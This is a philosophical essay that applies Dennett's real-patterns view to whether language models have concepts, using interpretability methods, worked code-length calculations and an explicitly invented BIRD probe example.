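# Dennett's real-patterns view as an account of concepts in language models

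## Concepts, content and the tools for reading a network

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. As it processes a passage, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to identify some property of the passage from these activations. Suppose a probe uses a model's activations to classify passages as about birds or not, and is nearly always right. Does the model have the concept BIRD?

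The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that beliefs are real in the way that patterns in data are real. In his account, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than an item-by-item list. Applied to language models, the real-patterns view holds that a model has the concept BIRD if attributing the concept to it gives a shorter description of its activations and behavior, and if that description predicts what the model will do. The view requires nothing more than this, and how good an account it is depends first on what one expects of a concept.

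### What philosophers ask of a concept

Philosophers write concepts in capitals to distinguish them from words and things, so BIRD is the concept, "bird" is the English word, and birds are the animals. They agree on little else about concepts. According to *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023), most cognitive scientists identify a concept with a mental representation, roughly a symbol in the head that occurs whenever someone thinks of the kind. Other philosophers identify it with an ability, so that having CAT means being able to tell cats from non-cats and draw certain inferences about cats. Still others take concepts to be abstract objects, the meanings that words express and thinkers grasp.

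For language models, the most important dispute about concepts is whether they are mental representations or abilities. Margolis and Laurence describe Dennett's example of a chess computer that can sensibly be said to think it should get its queen out early, even though its programmers know that it contains no representation with that content. Those who favor representations reply that abilities alone don't explain how people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts. A stock of reusable mental parts would explain it.

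On a neutral working definition, a *concept* is what lets a system sort things as being of a kind and draw conclusions about them as that kind. Someone who sorts the thing on the lawn as a bird can use what she already knows about birds to conclude that it may well fly off, and when she learns that birds have feathers, she can apply that to the next bird too. Shea (2024) gives this example in *Concepts* and also shows why sorting alone is not enough for having a concept. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds "r" and "l", but they don't need a representation of "r" that they could use in deliberate thinking to hear it.

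Sorting also requires handling untypical members of a kind and misleading appearances. People count penguins as birds, but they are generally slower and less accurate with untypical cases than with typical ones. Children reliably insist that an animal born a skunk remains a skunk even after it comes to look and behave like a cat.

Many theorists also require that concepts can be recombined, which the philosopher Gareth Evans called the generality constraint. Someone who has the concepts ANJI, LOVES and BRYCE can think that Anji loves Bryce or that Bryce loves Anji, and can put any other individual she has a concept of in either place. A system with BIRD should likewise be able to represent a sleeping bird or a bird in a lawsuit, which a system limited to a fixed stock of bird phrases could not do. The working definition requires recombination only as far as it is needed for drawing conclusions.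 Shea's own definition is stricter and makes concepts elements of deliberate conscious thought. Applied to a language model, it would make whether the model has the concept BIRD depend on whether the model is conscious. The looser definition has the advantage of keeping these questions separate.

### Words, contents and vehicles

Having a concept differs from having a word. Shea notes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that people seem to have concepts they lack words for, and that a single word, such as "bank", can have two unrelated meanings. So a model that produces "bird" in the right places has shown that it can use the word, which is inconclusive evidence that it has the concept.

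The *content* of a state is what the state is about, or what it represents as true. Its *vehicle* is the physical or computational state that carries this content. A road sign's vehicle is a piece of painted metal, and its content is that there is a bend ahead, which may be false. In a network, the vehicle might be a pattern of activations and the content might be that the passage is about a bird.

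Researchers who study the insides of networks often confuse the vehicle of a representation with its content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces the confusion to the word "feature", which sometimes refers to a component of the network and sometimes to a property of the input, such as positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. Finding out which contents a model represents is a separate task from finding the vehicles that carry them. A probe locates a candidate vehicle. If a researcher labels that vehicle "about a bird", the label is a hypothesis about its content, and theories of content differ over what would make "about a bird" correct rather than, say, "about something that flies".

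### How researchers read and edit a network

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal settings so that it gives good probabilities for the next token given all the earlier ones:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", for instance, the most probable next token might be "be". To generate text, the program appends a probable token and runs again on the longer sequence. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) argue that a system's training goal does not fully describe what the system learned to do. They use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that such a system only predicts tokens and therefore cannot have anything like concepts. Finding out whether it does requires examining the trained network.

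The network turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and successive layers revise the vector in light of the surrounding text. These numbers are the *activations*. If the vector at one token in one layer, written *h*, contains 4,000 numbers, it marks a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and we can measure how far that point lies along any direction. Directions are more useful here than single neurons. Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that one neuron often helps encode several concepts, and that a network can encode more features than it has dimensions, with some interference among them.

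A linear *probe* is a direction *w* together with a threshold. It computes

*w · h + b*

and answers "bird" when the result is above zero. Fitting the probe means adjusting *w* and *b* on passages whose correct label the researcher knows. With thousands of adjustable numbers, though, a probe can fit its training passages by picking up accidents of those particular texts. Researchers therefore set some labeled passages aside and report the probe's score on them, its *held-out accuracy*. A high score is evidence that the information is there to read, which is still short of showing that the model uses it.

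To find out about use, researchers edit the activations and look at the output. *Ablation* originally meant switching off neurons, and it now also covers removing a direction. If *w* has length one, the edited vector is

*h′ = h − (w · h) w*

so that nothing of *h* remains along *w*, and the probe gives the same answer whatever the passage. A new probe may still find the property along some other direction. For that reason one method, iterative nullspace projection, repeats the cycle: fit a probe, remove its direction, fit another on what is left. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations. The model then got worse at matching verbs to their subjects, as in "The keys to the cabinet are", which is good evidence that it had been using the information.

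*Steering* adds a direction instead of removing it:

*h′ = h + αw*

where the number *α* sets the strength of the push. A close relative appears in work on the language model BERT. The experimenters fitted probes for whether a word stands inside a relative clause, and then moved the activation for a missing verb across the boundary, toward "inside" or toward "outside". The verb's subject stood on the far side of a relative clause. If the model uses clause boundaries as English grammar requires, Millière and Buckner explain, a push toward "inside" should produce more agreement errors and a push toward "outside" fewer. The edit thus tests a specific prediction, and a general worsening of the output would not confirm it.

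A probe requires the researcher to name a property in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each of the model's activations as a sum of a few of them. The researcher interprets the directions afterwards. The researcher's choices partly determine how many directions the autoencoder finds and how finely they divide things, and Williams and colleagues doubt that any one division has to be the true one.

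### Realism, instrumentalism and Dennett's stances

Even if these tools find a direction that a probe reads well and whose removal changes the output, philosophers could still disagree about whether the model sorts anything *as a bird*. They would be repeating an older disagreement about belief, by which they mean, roughly, the attitude of taking something to be the case (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006).

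Realists hold that beliefs and other mental states exist and that who has which is an objective fact. Eliminativists hold that no such states exist and that every attribution of one is false. Instrumentalists treat the attributions as tools for predicting behavior, and do not take their usefulness to show that anything inside the system corresponds to them.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) tried to combine elements of realist and interpretation-based views of belief. He argued that belief is a perfectly objective phenomenon, but that one can discern it only by adopting a certain predictive strategy, and can confirm it only by seeing how well that strategy works. This position is a form of *interpretationism*, the view that a system has a mental state if and only if its behavior is well explained by attributing that state. Dennett called this strategy, along with two others, a stance.

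Taking the *physical stance* means predicting a thing's behavior from what it is made of and the laws of nature, as a cook does when foreseeing what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Taking the *design stance* means assuming that the thing will behave as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This shortcut works only for designed behavior, so predicting what a clock full of liquid helium will do requires going back to physics.

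The *intentional stance* is further removed from the mechanism. We treat a system as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on them. For example, we might predict that a chess computer won't take a knight because it knows it would then lose its rook. Dennett holds that any system whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense.

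Critics found it hard to say whether this made Dennett a realist or an instrumentalist. Stich reports in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism* that Dennett once called his account "instrumentalism" and later thought that choice of label "a tactical error". In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compared beliefs to centers of gravity, which are abstract points but useful in physics. He placed his "mild realism" between the views of Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are real only if the pattern also appears as a pattern of structures in the brain, and Paul Churchland, who expected neuroscience to find a better pattern and make belief talk obsolete. In the end, Dennett left the choice between realism and instrumentalism to anyone who still found the labels helpful.

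The debate over language models has produced much the same range of positions. Some skeptics regard talk of a model's beliefs as a category error, and fictionalists allow it as a useful pretense. At the other end, as Millière and Buckner report, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that if a chatbot literally answers questions, as everyone says it does, we are also justified in attributing to it the beliefs that answering presupposes. Dennett's examples mostly concern systems that an observer predicts from the outside. An observer of a language model can also record its activations, so the data to be described include both its outputs and its internal activity.

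### The BIRD example

An invented case makes the question concrete. All its numbers are made up for illustration.

A researcher collects 10,000 short passages, half about a bird and half about something else. She runs each passage through a language model and records the activation vector at the last token, in a layer about halfway through the network. She fits a linear probe on 8,000 passages and tests it on the other 2,000, again half about birds. The probe classifies 1,880 of them correctly, a held-out accuracy of 94%.

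Most of her bird passages mention flying and most of the others do not, so "mentions flying" is a *proxy*, a property that correlates with the concept in the test data but is not the concept. The 2,000 held-out passages divide as follows.

| | Mentions flying | Does not mention flying |
|---|---|---|
| About a bird | 900 | 100 |
| Not about a bird | 100 | 900 |

A classifier that detected flying perfectly but ignored birds would score 90%. It would misclassify 200 passages: the 100 on subjects such as penguins walking to their colony, and the 100 on subjects such as delayed airliners.

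To see what the model does with the information, the researcher also adds "Its body has a covering of" after each held-out passage and checks whether "feathers" is the most probable continuation. It is for 930 of the thousand bird passages and 40 of the others. The researcher kept only passages that never mention feathers, so this is the closest the example comes to the model drawing a conclusion about something from its being a bird.

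Finally, she can edit the activations. She can ablate the probe's direction while the model processes a passage about penguins and see whether "feathers" becomes less probable, or add the direction during a passage about a truck and see whether the model describes the truck as having feathers.

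## Dennett's test for whether a pattern is real

The researcher in the bird example has thousands of long lists of numbers and one short description of them, "about a bird." To decide whether that description picks out a real pattern, she needs to know what makes a pattern in any data real. Dennett worked this out in *Real Patterns* using simpler cases than beliefs or concepts, first abstract points and then pictures made of dots.

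### Centers of gravity and lost socks

Dennett compared beliefs to centers of gravity, which are mathematical points, and philosophers objected for opposite reasons. Peter Smith thought centers of gravity were useful but strictly speaking false, since the Earth and the Moon are not two point masses pulling on each other. Fred Dretske thought they were perfectly real, as the points through which the combined force acts. Dennett replied with another abstract point, the "lost sock center", the center of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he ever lost.

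The lost sock center is defined as exactly as any center of gravity, and if abstract points exist at all, both exist. But an engineer can use a truck's center of gravity to predict whether the truck will tip over on a slope, while nothing anyone wants to predict depends on the lost sock center. Dennett put aside the question of whether abstract objects exist and asked which of them deserve a place in science. He thought centers of gravity do because they are "good abstract objects". He could define "good" more exactly for patterns.

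### Six frames and one bar code

Dennett printed six pictures, called frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along every row, which makes five black squares with white squares between them. Dennett named this pattern *bar code*. The program also added noise by giving some dots the wrong color: 25 percent of them in frame A, 10 in B, 25 in C, 1 in D, 33 in E and 50 in F. The squares are almost perfect in D and still visible in E. They are not visible in F, because flipping half the dots at random makes each dot equally likely to be black or white.

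Dennett thought that a pattern is by definition something that could be recognized, so an indiscernible pattern is close to a contradiction. He therefore resisted saying that bar code is present in frame F but we can't see it, even though the same program made all six frames. The pattern need not be recognizable by human eyes, however. If we cut the 900 dots of frame B into groups of four and write each group as one hexadecimal digit, the result looks like gibberish to us, though the data are the same. Creatures with other senses or interests might find patterns that we miss.

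Dennett borrowed an idea from information theory to make discernibility independent of anyone's eyesight. We can always send someone a frame as a *bit map*, which gives the color of each dot in turn and takes 900 bits. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if the shortest program that produces it is about as long as the series. A series that isn't random therefore has a shorter description. For Dennett, a pattern in the data is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

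Dennett requires a description to belong to a general system that could describe any frame of 900 dots. This rules out sending only the name "F", which takes just a few bits, to a receiver who already has a copy of frame F. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so a system that names each of them needs names 900 bits long.

### Counting the bits

Dennett gave no figures for the length of his descriptions, and working them out shows how much the test depends on the choice of code. The code length of a description has two parts. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, writes it as

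*L(M) + L(D | M)*

where *L(M)* is the number of bits needed to state the model, or rule, and *L(D | M)* is the number needed to state the data once the receiver has the rule. For a frame, the second part is the cost of the exceptions.

Dennett imagined sending frame D as bar code "with the following exceptions", followed by a list of the wrong dots' numbers. Identifying one dot among 900 takes ten bits. Frame D has about nine exceptions, which take 90 bits to list, so the description is far shorter than the bit map. But frame B has about ninety exceptions, so the list alone takes 900 bits, as many as the bit map, and frame A's list takes 2,250. With this simple code, only frame D would contain a real pattern, although anyone can see the squares in B.

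A better code fixes this. If each dot has a probability *p* of being wrong, an ideal code spends −log₂(*p*) bits on each wrong dot and −log₂(1 − *p*) bits on each right one. At 25 percent noise this is 2 bits for a wrong dot and about 0.4 for a right one. The average per dot is the *entropy* of the noise:

*H(p) = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)*

and the exceptions in a whole frame cost about 900 · *H(p)* bits. Suppose that it takes another 30 bits to state the rule and the noise rate. The 30 is an invented figure, but a plausible one for so simple a rule.

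| Frame | Noise | Bits for exceptions | Total with rule | Saving over bit map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 73 | 103 | 797 |
| B | 10% | 422 | 452 | 448 |
| A and C | 25% | 730 | 760 | 140 |
| E | 33% | 823 | 853 | 47 |
| F | 50% | 900 | 930 | −30 |

Noise quickly reduces the saving. When a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing the exceptions already takes four fifths as many bits as the bit map. Frame E still passes by 47 bits, which is very unlikely to be luck. If we fix the code before looking at the data, a purely random frame has at most a 1 in 2⁴⁷ chance, or about 1 in 140 trillion, of coming out at least 47 bits shorter than its bit map. Frame F fails because the rule takes 30 bits to state and saves none.

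Whether a pattern counts as real also depends on how much data there is. At 45 percent noise, bar code saves only about 6.5 bits per frame, fewer than it takes to state the rule. Over five such frames it saves about 32 bits, which is more than the rule takes. Bar code is therefore a real pattern in the five frames together but not in any single frame. This fits Dennett's description of a frame as a window on an indefinitely larger world of data, and it is reasonable that a faint pattern should need a larger window.

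Dennett generated the noise in frame F with a computer's random number generator. He remarks in a footnote that such generators aren't really random, since a short program produces all their digits, and so comes close to noticing a complication. Someone who knew the program and its starting number could describe F exactly by saying to print bar code and then flip the dots that the generator picks. Over enough frames, this description would be much shorter than the bit maps, and bar code would be part of it. Dennett's verdict on F is therefore right for true coin tosses, but for the frame he printed it is right only relative to descriptions that list the exceptions one by one.

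In general, nobody can be sure of having found the shortest description. Gładziejewski points out that the length of the shortest program for a series is not computable, so scientists compare the code lengths of particular models instead. A good model is easy to miss, even in his own example. He compares three models of the 16-bit string 0110111001101110, counting each error as one bit for simplicity. Repeating "01" eight times takes 2 bits plus 10 for errors, repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 bits plus 2 for errors, and copying the string takes 16 bits. The second is the shortest of the three, at 10 bits, but repeating "01101110" twice takes only 8 bits and reproduces the string without errors. So a short enough description shows that a pattern is real, but a researcher's failure to find one is only weak evidence that there is no pattern.

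### Three attitudes to noise

Dennett describes three ways we may want to treat noise. If we want an exact copy of frame A, our description has to list every exception. If we care that there is noise but not where it falls, "bar code with 25% noise" is enough, and frames A and C count as the same. If we want to ignore the noise, or even remove it as a copy editor removes misspellings, we can just say "bar code".

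A description can be fairly compared with the bit map only if it also gives the receiver the exact frame. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out that randomness is easy to compress if we just want to reproduce the statistics, since we can model coin tossing by tossing a coin. In this sense, "bar code with 50% noise" and "all black with 50% noise" are both short, accurate descriptions of frame F, which is a good reason not to take either as evidence of a pattern. Anyone who wants to tolerate noise should first count the bits needed to list it.

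The way Dennett made the frames can also mislead. He started with a clean pattern and then added noise to it. Brons (2019), in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, argues that the analogy with belief needs noise that is there from the beginning, like the hiss in a sound recording. On this reading, the frame comes first, and bar code is an idealization of it that never existed separately.

Dennett made a second set of pictures that fits this reading better. He scattered black dots most densely around five vertical lines, so the bars had no edges. Then he repeatedly placed a window three dots high at random positions and gave all the dots in it the majority color. Edges gradually appeared, until the picture looked much like a noisy bar code, though it had not started from a clean one. Someone looking closely can tell the two kinds of picture apart, because the edges in the second kind are often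 a dot out of place. Dennett thought it could still be rational to ignore the difference and describe both as bar code. Whether the pattern is real depends on the data and how well the description fits them, and the process that produced the data doesn't have to contain a clean copy.

### Jones and Brown place their bets

Different people can find different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series. Jones bets on the bar code pattern and expects to be wrong 33 percent of the time, as in frame E. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and his more complicated rule is wrong only 5 percent of the time. Brown tells Jones that the bar code pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he is getting rich by betting on it, which he could not do if it were an illusion.

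At 5 percent noise, encoding Brown's exceptions takes about 258 bits per frame, against 823 for Jones. Brown's rule can therefore be up to 565 bits longer than Jones's and still give a shorter description of a single frame. Over ten frames, this limit rises to about 5,650 bits if the rule holds for all of them, because Brown states his rule once and saves bits on exceptions in every frame. With enough data, a rule of any fixed length will shorten the total description if it keeps reducing the errors.

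In such cases, statisticians can use the *minimum description length* principle and choose the model with the smallest total code length. This would settle the argument between Jones and Brown that Dennett leaves to taste, at least if they are arguing about who has the shorter description. Jones's pattern would still be real, because Dennett's criterion requires only a description shorter than the bit map, and bar code meets it in frame E whatever Brown has found. Brown's rule has to meet the same criterion. His description of a single frame must include 258 bits of exceptions, so it is longer than the bit map if the rule takes more than 642 bits to state.

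Code length also leaves out how long a pattern takes to use, which can favor Jones. At even odds and a dollar a bet, he gains 34 cents per bet on average and Brown gains 90. If Brown's rule takes so long to work out that Jones can place three bets for every one of Brown's, Jones makes more money with the less accurate pattern. Dennett thinks this trade-off is everywhere in nature. He borrows an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt: a bird that eats insects tracks them one at a time, while an anteater averages over the area where the ants are. Scientists make the same trade-off when they use Newton's mechanics for everyday calculations, though they know that Einstein's is more accurate.

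So code length settles one question that Dennett leaves open, but computing time is a separate matter. The importance of computing time depends on what the bettor needs, how dangerous errors are and how much time is available. The computing time itself is still objective, because the rule and the computer determine it.

### A chess player in the Game of Life

The amount of computation required matters much more in Dennett's next example, the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It uses a grid of square cells, each of them on or off, and each cell has eight neighbors. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbors on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three neighbors on turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Using only these rules, anyone who knows the grid at one moment can work out every later moment without error. Dennett calls this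 approach the physical stance.

Some arrangements of cells are worth naming. Three cells in a row become a column of three, then a row again, and keep alternating. A *glider* is a group of five cells that changes shape and, after four ticks, has its original shape again one cell further along the diagonal. An *eater* can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. Strictly, nothing in this world moves, since cells only turn on and off, but someone who thinks in terms of gliders can predict the grid with very little work. To follow a lone glider for 400 ticks on a grid of 200 by 200 cells, one could apply the rule 16 million times or simply note that the glider will move 100 cells along the diagonal. The shortcut may give the wrong answer, because stray debris can break the glider on its way.

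One can in principle use gliders and eaters to build a universal Turing machine, which can run any computer program. The science writer William Poundstone estimated that a version able to reproduce itself would take about 10¹³ cells. With cells one millimeter wide, the screen would be three kilometers across. If the machine ran a chess program, an observer who recognized it as a computer could stop tracking gliders and predict its next symbols from its program. An observer who recognized it as a chess player could ignore the program too and work out White's best move. Dennett compares the effort of finding that move in one's head with that of calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, or about 10¹⁸ applications of the rule. Predicting this way is again risky, because the program may play badly or debris may wreck the machine mid-game.

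Dennett calls the difference one of compression, but the saving differs from the one in the frames. The rule of Life is a few lines long, and together with the starting grid it determines everything that will happen. The two therefore describe the grid's history exactly in few bits, without gliders or chess. The chess player's view saves an enormous amount of calculation, because the player predicts the next move rather than every cell. Dennett's two main examples therefore support two different tests, a shorter description and prediction with less calculation, and a pattern may do well on one and badly on the other.

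### Five views of belief

With these examples in hand, Dennett arranged five philosophers by how real they take the pattern of belief to be.

- Fodor, at the realist end, requires matching structures in the brain.
- Donald Davidson holds that beliefs are real without such structures, and that different interpretations of a person are like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, two ways of measuring the same thing.
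- Dennett agrees about the structures, but thinks that two good interpretations of someone can make conflicting predictions with no deeper fact to decide between them.
- Richard Rorty holds that the pattern is only in the eye of the beholder.
- Churchland, at the other end, denies that there are beliefs and expects neuroscience to replace talk of them.

Dennett appeals to betting in his replies to both Rorty and Churchland. In reply to Rorty, he says that astrologers also see elaborate patterns in events, but that people have got rich only by selling those patterns to others, not by betting on them. He takes this to be an objective difference between astrology and ordinary talk about beliefs. In reply to Churchland, he grants that a full description of the neurons would predict more than belief talk does, but says it would be close to a bit map and so cumbersome that few people would want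 to use it.

### Later versions of the test

Philosophers of science have since applied the idea of real patterns well outside the philosophy of mind. *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (Millhouse, Petersen and Ross, 2026) collects some of this work, on subjects from physics and biological species to welfare economics. Dennett had planned to write a short response to each chapter (Millhouse, in the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature*, 2026), but he died before the book came out.

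The best-known revision came earlier, in James Ladyman and Don Ross's *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They require a real pattern to be *projectible*, meaning that it continues to hold in data beyond those in which someone found it. Dennett's bettors need this too, since they bet on the next dot, but his definition covers only the data at hand. The difference matters if, for example, a printer produces one perfect frame of bar code and then switches to something else. Bar code would still compress the first frame, but anyone who kept betting on it would lose.

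Ladyman and Ross also changed the economy condition, stating it in terms of *logical depth*, which is roughly how long a computer must run to produce some data from their shortest description. The condition therefore takes computing time into account. They also require that the pattern be indispensable, meaning that no physically possible device could make the same predictions by using another real pattern of lower logical depth. In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) says they wanted to prevent the number of real patterns from exploding and to stop reality from depending on how much noise an observer will tolerate.

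McAllister objects that the indispensability condition, as he reads it, allows at most one real pattern in any set of data. He gives scientific examples of data with several. The sea surface follows an ellipsoid, about 20 kilometers higher at the equator than at the poles, because the Earth rotates. Relative to this ellipsoid, it also has broad hills and valleys, around 150 meters higher near Iceland than near Sri Lanka, because the Earth's mass is uneven. Tides, currents and wind produce smaller patterns. The ellipsoid is simple but leaves large errors, and the more complicated patterns fit the measurements better, so it would be strange to call only one of them real.

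He also objects to projectibility itself. We can describe any new data as the old pattern plus some amount of noise, so saying that a pattern fails to project only means that there is more noise than before, and he finds any limit on the noise arbitrary. But code length provides a limit that isn't arbitrary. Suppose a receiver already knows bar code and uses the code that is ideal for 25 percent noise. For a new frame, this code is shorter than the bit map if fewer than about 37 percent of the dots are wrong. Above that, the receiver would do better with the bit map, which assumes no pattern.

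McAllister's objection to economy of description is harder to answer in this way. Suppose the most economical pattern in some data is caused by something in the world. By changing the other causes, an experimenter could add so much noise that a different pattern, which nothing in particular causes, would compress the new data better. The original pattern would then pass the test in one experiment and fail it in the next, though its cause was present in both. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses compression to find out what causes the data. Dennett can accept it, because he only ever asked for a pattern *in some data*, and frames D and F already differ in this way. But then calling a pattern "real" no longer means that something with that shape produced it.

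Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, warns against relying too much on the Game of Life. Its grid is a lowest level of description that determines everything else, whereas physicists have no such level because their most fundamental theories are incomplete. Gliders also show up in only one kind of data. Scientists trust that something exists when they can detect it in several independent ways, as they came to trust in atoms when very different experiments gave the same figure for the number of atoms in a given amount of matter. A language model is closer to the Game of Life in having a lowest level, because a researcher with access to the model can record every number it computes. Ladyman's point about independent detection is therefore more useful for the bird example, where a pattern in the activations and a pattern in the answers about feathers would be two separate sources of evidence.

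Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, thinks the idea of real patterns is a major step forward but only part of the answer. He considers a small box of fluid that holds about 10²⁴ atoms. Giving every atom's position and velocity takes six numbers per atom, while fluid dynamics describes the same box by how density, pressure and temperature vary across it. Wallace takes the fluid to be a real pattern in the atoms' behavior. He bases this on a principle he calls Dennett's Criterion, under which whether a pattern is real depends on how useful the theories that include it are, especially for explanation and prediction, rather than on a count of bits.

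He worries about the word "real". We can pick out and talk about useless patterns too, so in one sense they also exist. If calling a pattern real just means that it is useful to treat it as real, then someone who uses fluid dynamics but won't call fluids real misses nothing, and the view becomes instrumentalism. If patterns are instead real according to some objective principle, such as the one Ladyman and Ross propose, it is unclear how anyone could know that it is the right one.

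Wallace's solution is to start from the mathematics. Physicists can derive the equations for fluids from those for atoms, given some assumptions about the starting state, and this derivation doesn't depend on what anyone finds useful. We then say which objects there are by putting the mathematics into ordinary language as best we can. Wallace sees no need to settle questions that the mathematics leaves open, such as whether a fluid's mass or density is more basic. This would suit a deflationist, since it leaves nothing about the relation between atoms and fluids to explain. But it relies on a derivation that physicists have largely completed, and nobody has one that leads from neurons to beliefs. Wallace himself extends the approach beyond physics only tentatively.

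Another objection is to Dennett's view that high-level models, being much simpler than low-level ones, are compressed versions of a system's detailed behavior. Millhouse (2021), in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns*, argues that the way data scientists work complicates this interpretation and undermines the usual case for real patterns. He concludes that defenders of real patterns need a revised research program. According to the Santa Fe Institute, he has also argued in later work that compressibility alone is not enough to judge a pattern.

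A model can be simple without compressing the detailed data. The pressure of a gas, for example, is a single number, and Boyle's law uses it to predict what will happen when the volume changes. But nobody can recover the positions of the molecules from the pressure. An exact description of the molecules would have to add nearly all of the missing detail to the law, and might be hardly shorter than a plain list. The law is a very good summary of a different and much smaller set of data, the measurements of pressure and volume. Someone who calls a pattern real because it compresses the data therefore has to specify which data, and whether the description must reproduce all of them or only the part that matters for the prediction.

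## The test restated for concepts in a language model

Dennett's test is for beliefs. A belief is a complete attitude, such as taking a passage to be about a penguin, and a concept is only one ingredient of it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, separates the search for a system's concepts from the search for its *propositional attitudes*, which are states like believing that something is so or wanting it to be so. He argues that finding concepts isn't enough, because a system in which KILL and HUMANS are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

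An observer who knows only that a model has the concept BIRD can't predict what the model will write next. She also has to attribute beliefs to it, such as that this passage is about a bird and that birds have feathers. Even then, one correct answer about feathers is weak evidence that the model has the concept, since it may have memorized a sentence containing the answer. Better evidence would be that its answers about feathers, eggs, beaks and nests are consistent with each other, for unfamiliar birds as well as familiar ones, and that they all change when the animal turns out to be a bat. The pattern that supports attributing a concept therefore involves many beliefs and inferences.

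Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from standing ones. He suggests that a network's activations would encode the active ones and its weights (the settings fixed by training) would encode the standing ones. The concept BIRD involves both. The model's classification of this passage as being about a bird would appear in the activations, but its readiness to infer feathers from that would lie in the weights. A researcher can observe that readiness only by seeing what the model does with many passages, so the data have to cover many inputs.

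Dennett supplied the criterion for patterns and applied it to belief. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, applied it to grammatical categories in language models, and other researchers have tested whether attributing beliefs to models helps predict their behavior. The code-length formula for concepts below is a reconstruction that combines these parts, and none of these writers is committed to it.

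### A published test for beliefs

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, started from the interpretationist view of belief. They gave models three sets of cases, each with an unknown yes-or-no fact: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player was the werewolf in Werewolf (a game in which players try to identify a hidden killer among them), and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average result.

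There were 500 cases of each kind, and the models answered 16 questions about each case. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet at stated odds. Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, their rule was

*logit Pr(yes to j | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z)*

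where *logit(p)* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The numbers *αⱼ* and *βⱼ* belong to the question and are the same in every case. The rule means that a higher degree of belief always pushes a given decision in the same direction.

This restriction matters because, as Smolin and Wilder point out, a single real number can encode any behavior if the rule for decoding it is flexible enough. Someone could store all 16 answers in the digits of *z*, and "the model's degree of belief" would then fit any set of answers without explaining them.

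Smolin and Wilder fitted the rule on some cases. For each new case, they inferred *z* from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered between 80 and 95 percent of comparisons correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and accounted for about 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Replacing *z* with a pair of numbers, or the rule with a more flexible curve, did not detectably improve the predictions. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate when they fitted the rule on two kinds of cases and tested it on the third.

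In a version of the test for BIRD, *z* would be the degree to which the model takes a passage to be about a bird, and the questions would be about feathers, eggs and nests. The model's belief about a passage is then the value of *z* for that passage. The concept is the set of links, the same for all passages, from a single *z* to many different answers. If the answers about feathers and eggs each needed a separate *z*, there would be little reason to attribute a single concept to the model.

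Smolin and Wilder use only outputs and measure how accurate the predictions are. Counting bits can put activations and outputs on the same scale, and it also penalizes complicated descriptions, which measuring accuracy does not.

### Counting the saving

Suppose that a sender has a record *R* of the network's activations and outputs on many inputs and wants to transmit it to a receiver. Without the concept, the sender uses the baseline *M₀*, and the code length is

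*L₀ = L(M₀) + L(R | M₀)*

With the concept *c*, it is

*L_c = L(M₀) + L(c) + L(place) + L(R | M₀, c, place)*

*L(c)* is the cost of stating the concept, which includes saying which inputs fall under it and how it bears on the outputs. *L(place)* is the cost of saying where in the activations it shows up, for example by giving a direction. The last term is the cost of whatever the description still gets wrong or leaves out. The saving is

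*S = L₀ − L_c*

and the network has the concept to the extent that this saving is positive and persists on new inputs.

The sender can't state the concept just by writing the word "bird", because a receiver who knows what birds are would supply much of the description without those bits being counted, like the receiver who already has a copy of Dennett's frame F. A strict way to count the bits for the concept is to make the sender mark each passage as about birds or not. This takes one bit per passage when half the passages are about birds.

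Some costs arise only once, such as the cost of giving the direction. If they come to *k* bits, and each passage saves *s* bits after the sender has paid for its label, then the saving on *n* passages is

*S = s · n − k*

The saving persists if *s* is still above zero when the researcher fixes the whole code on one set of passages and counts bits on another. On this test, having a concept is a matter of degree, which seems right for a system that might handle robins well and penguins badly. But the size of *S* also depends on how many passages and questions the record contains, so comparing two networks makes sense only on the same record.

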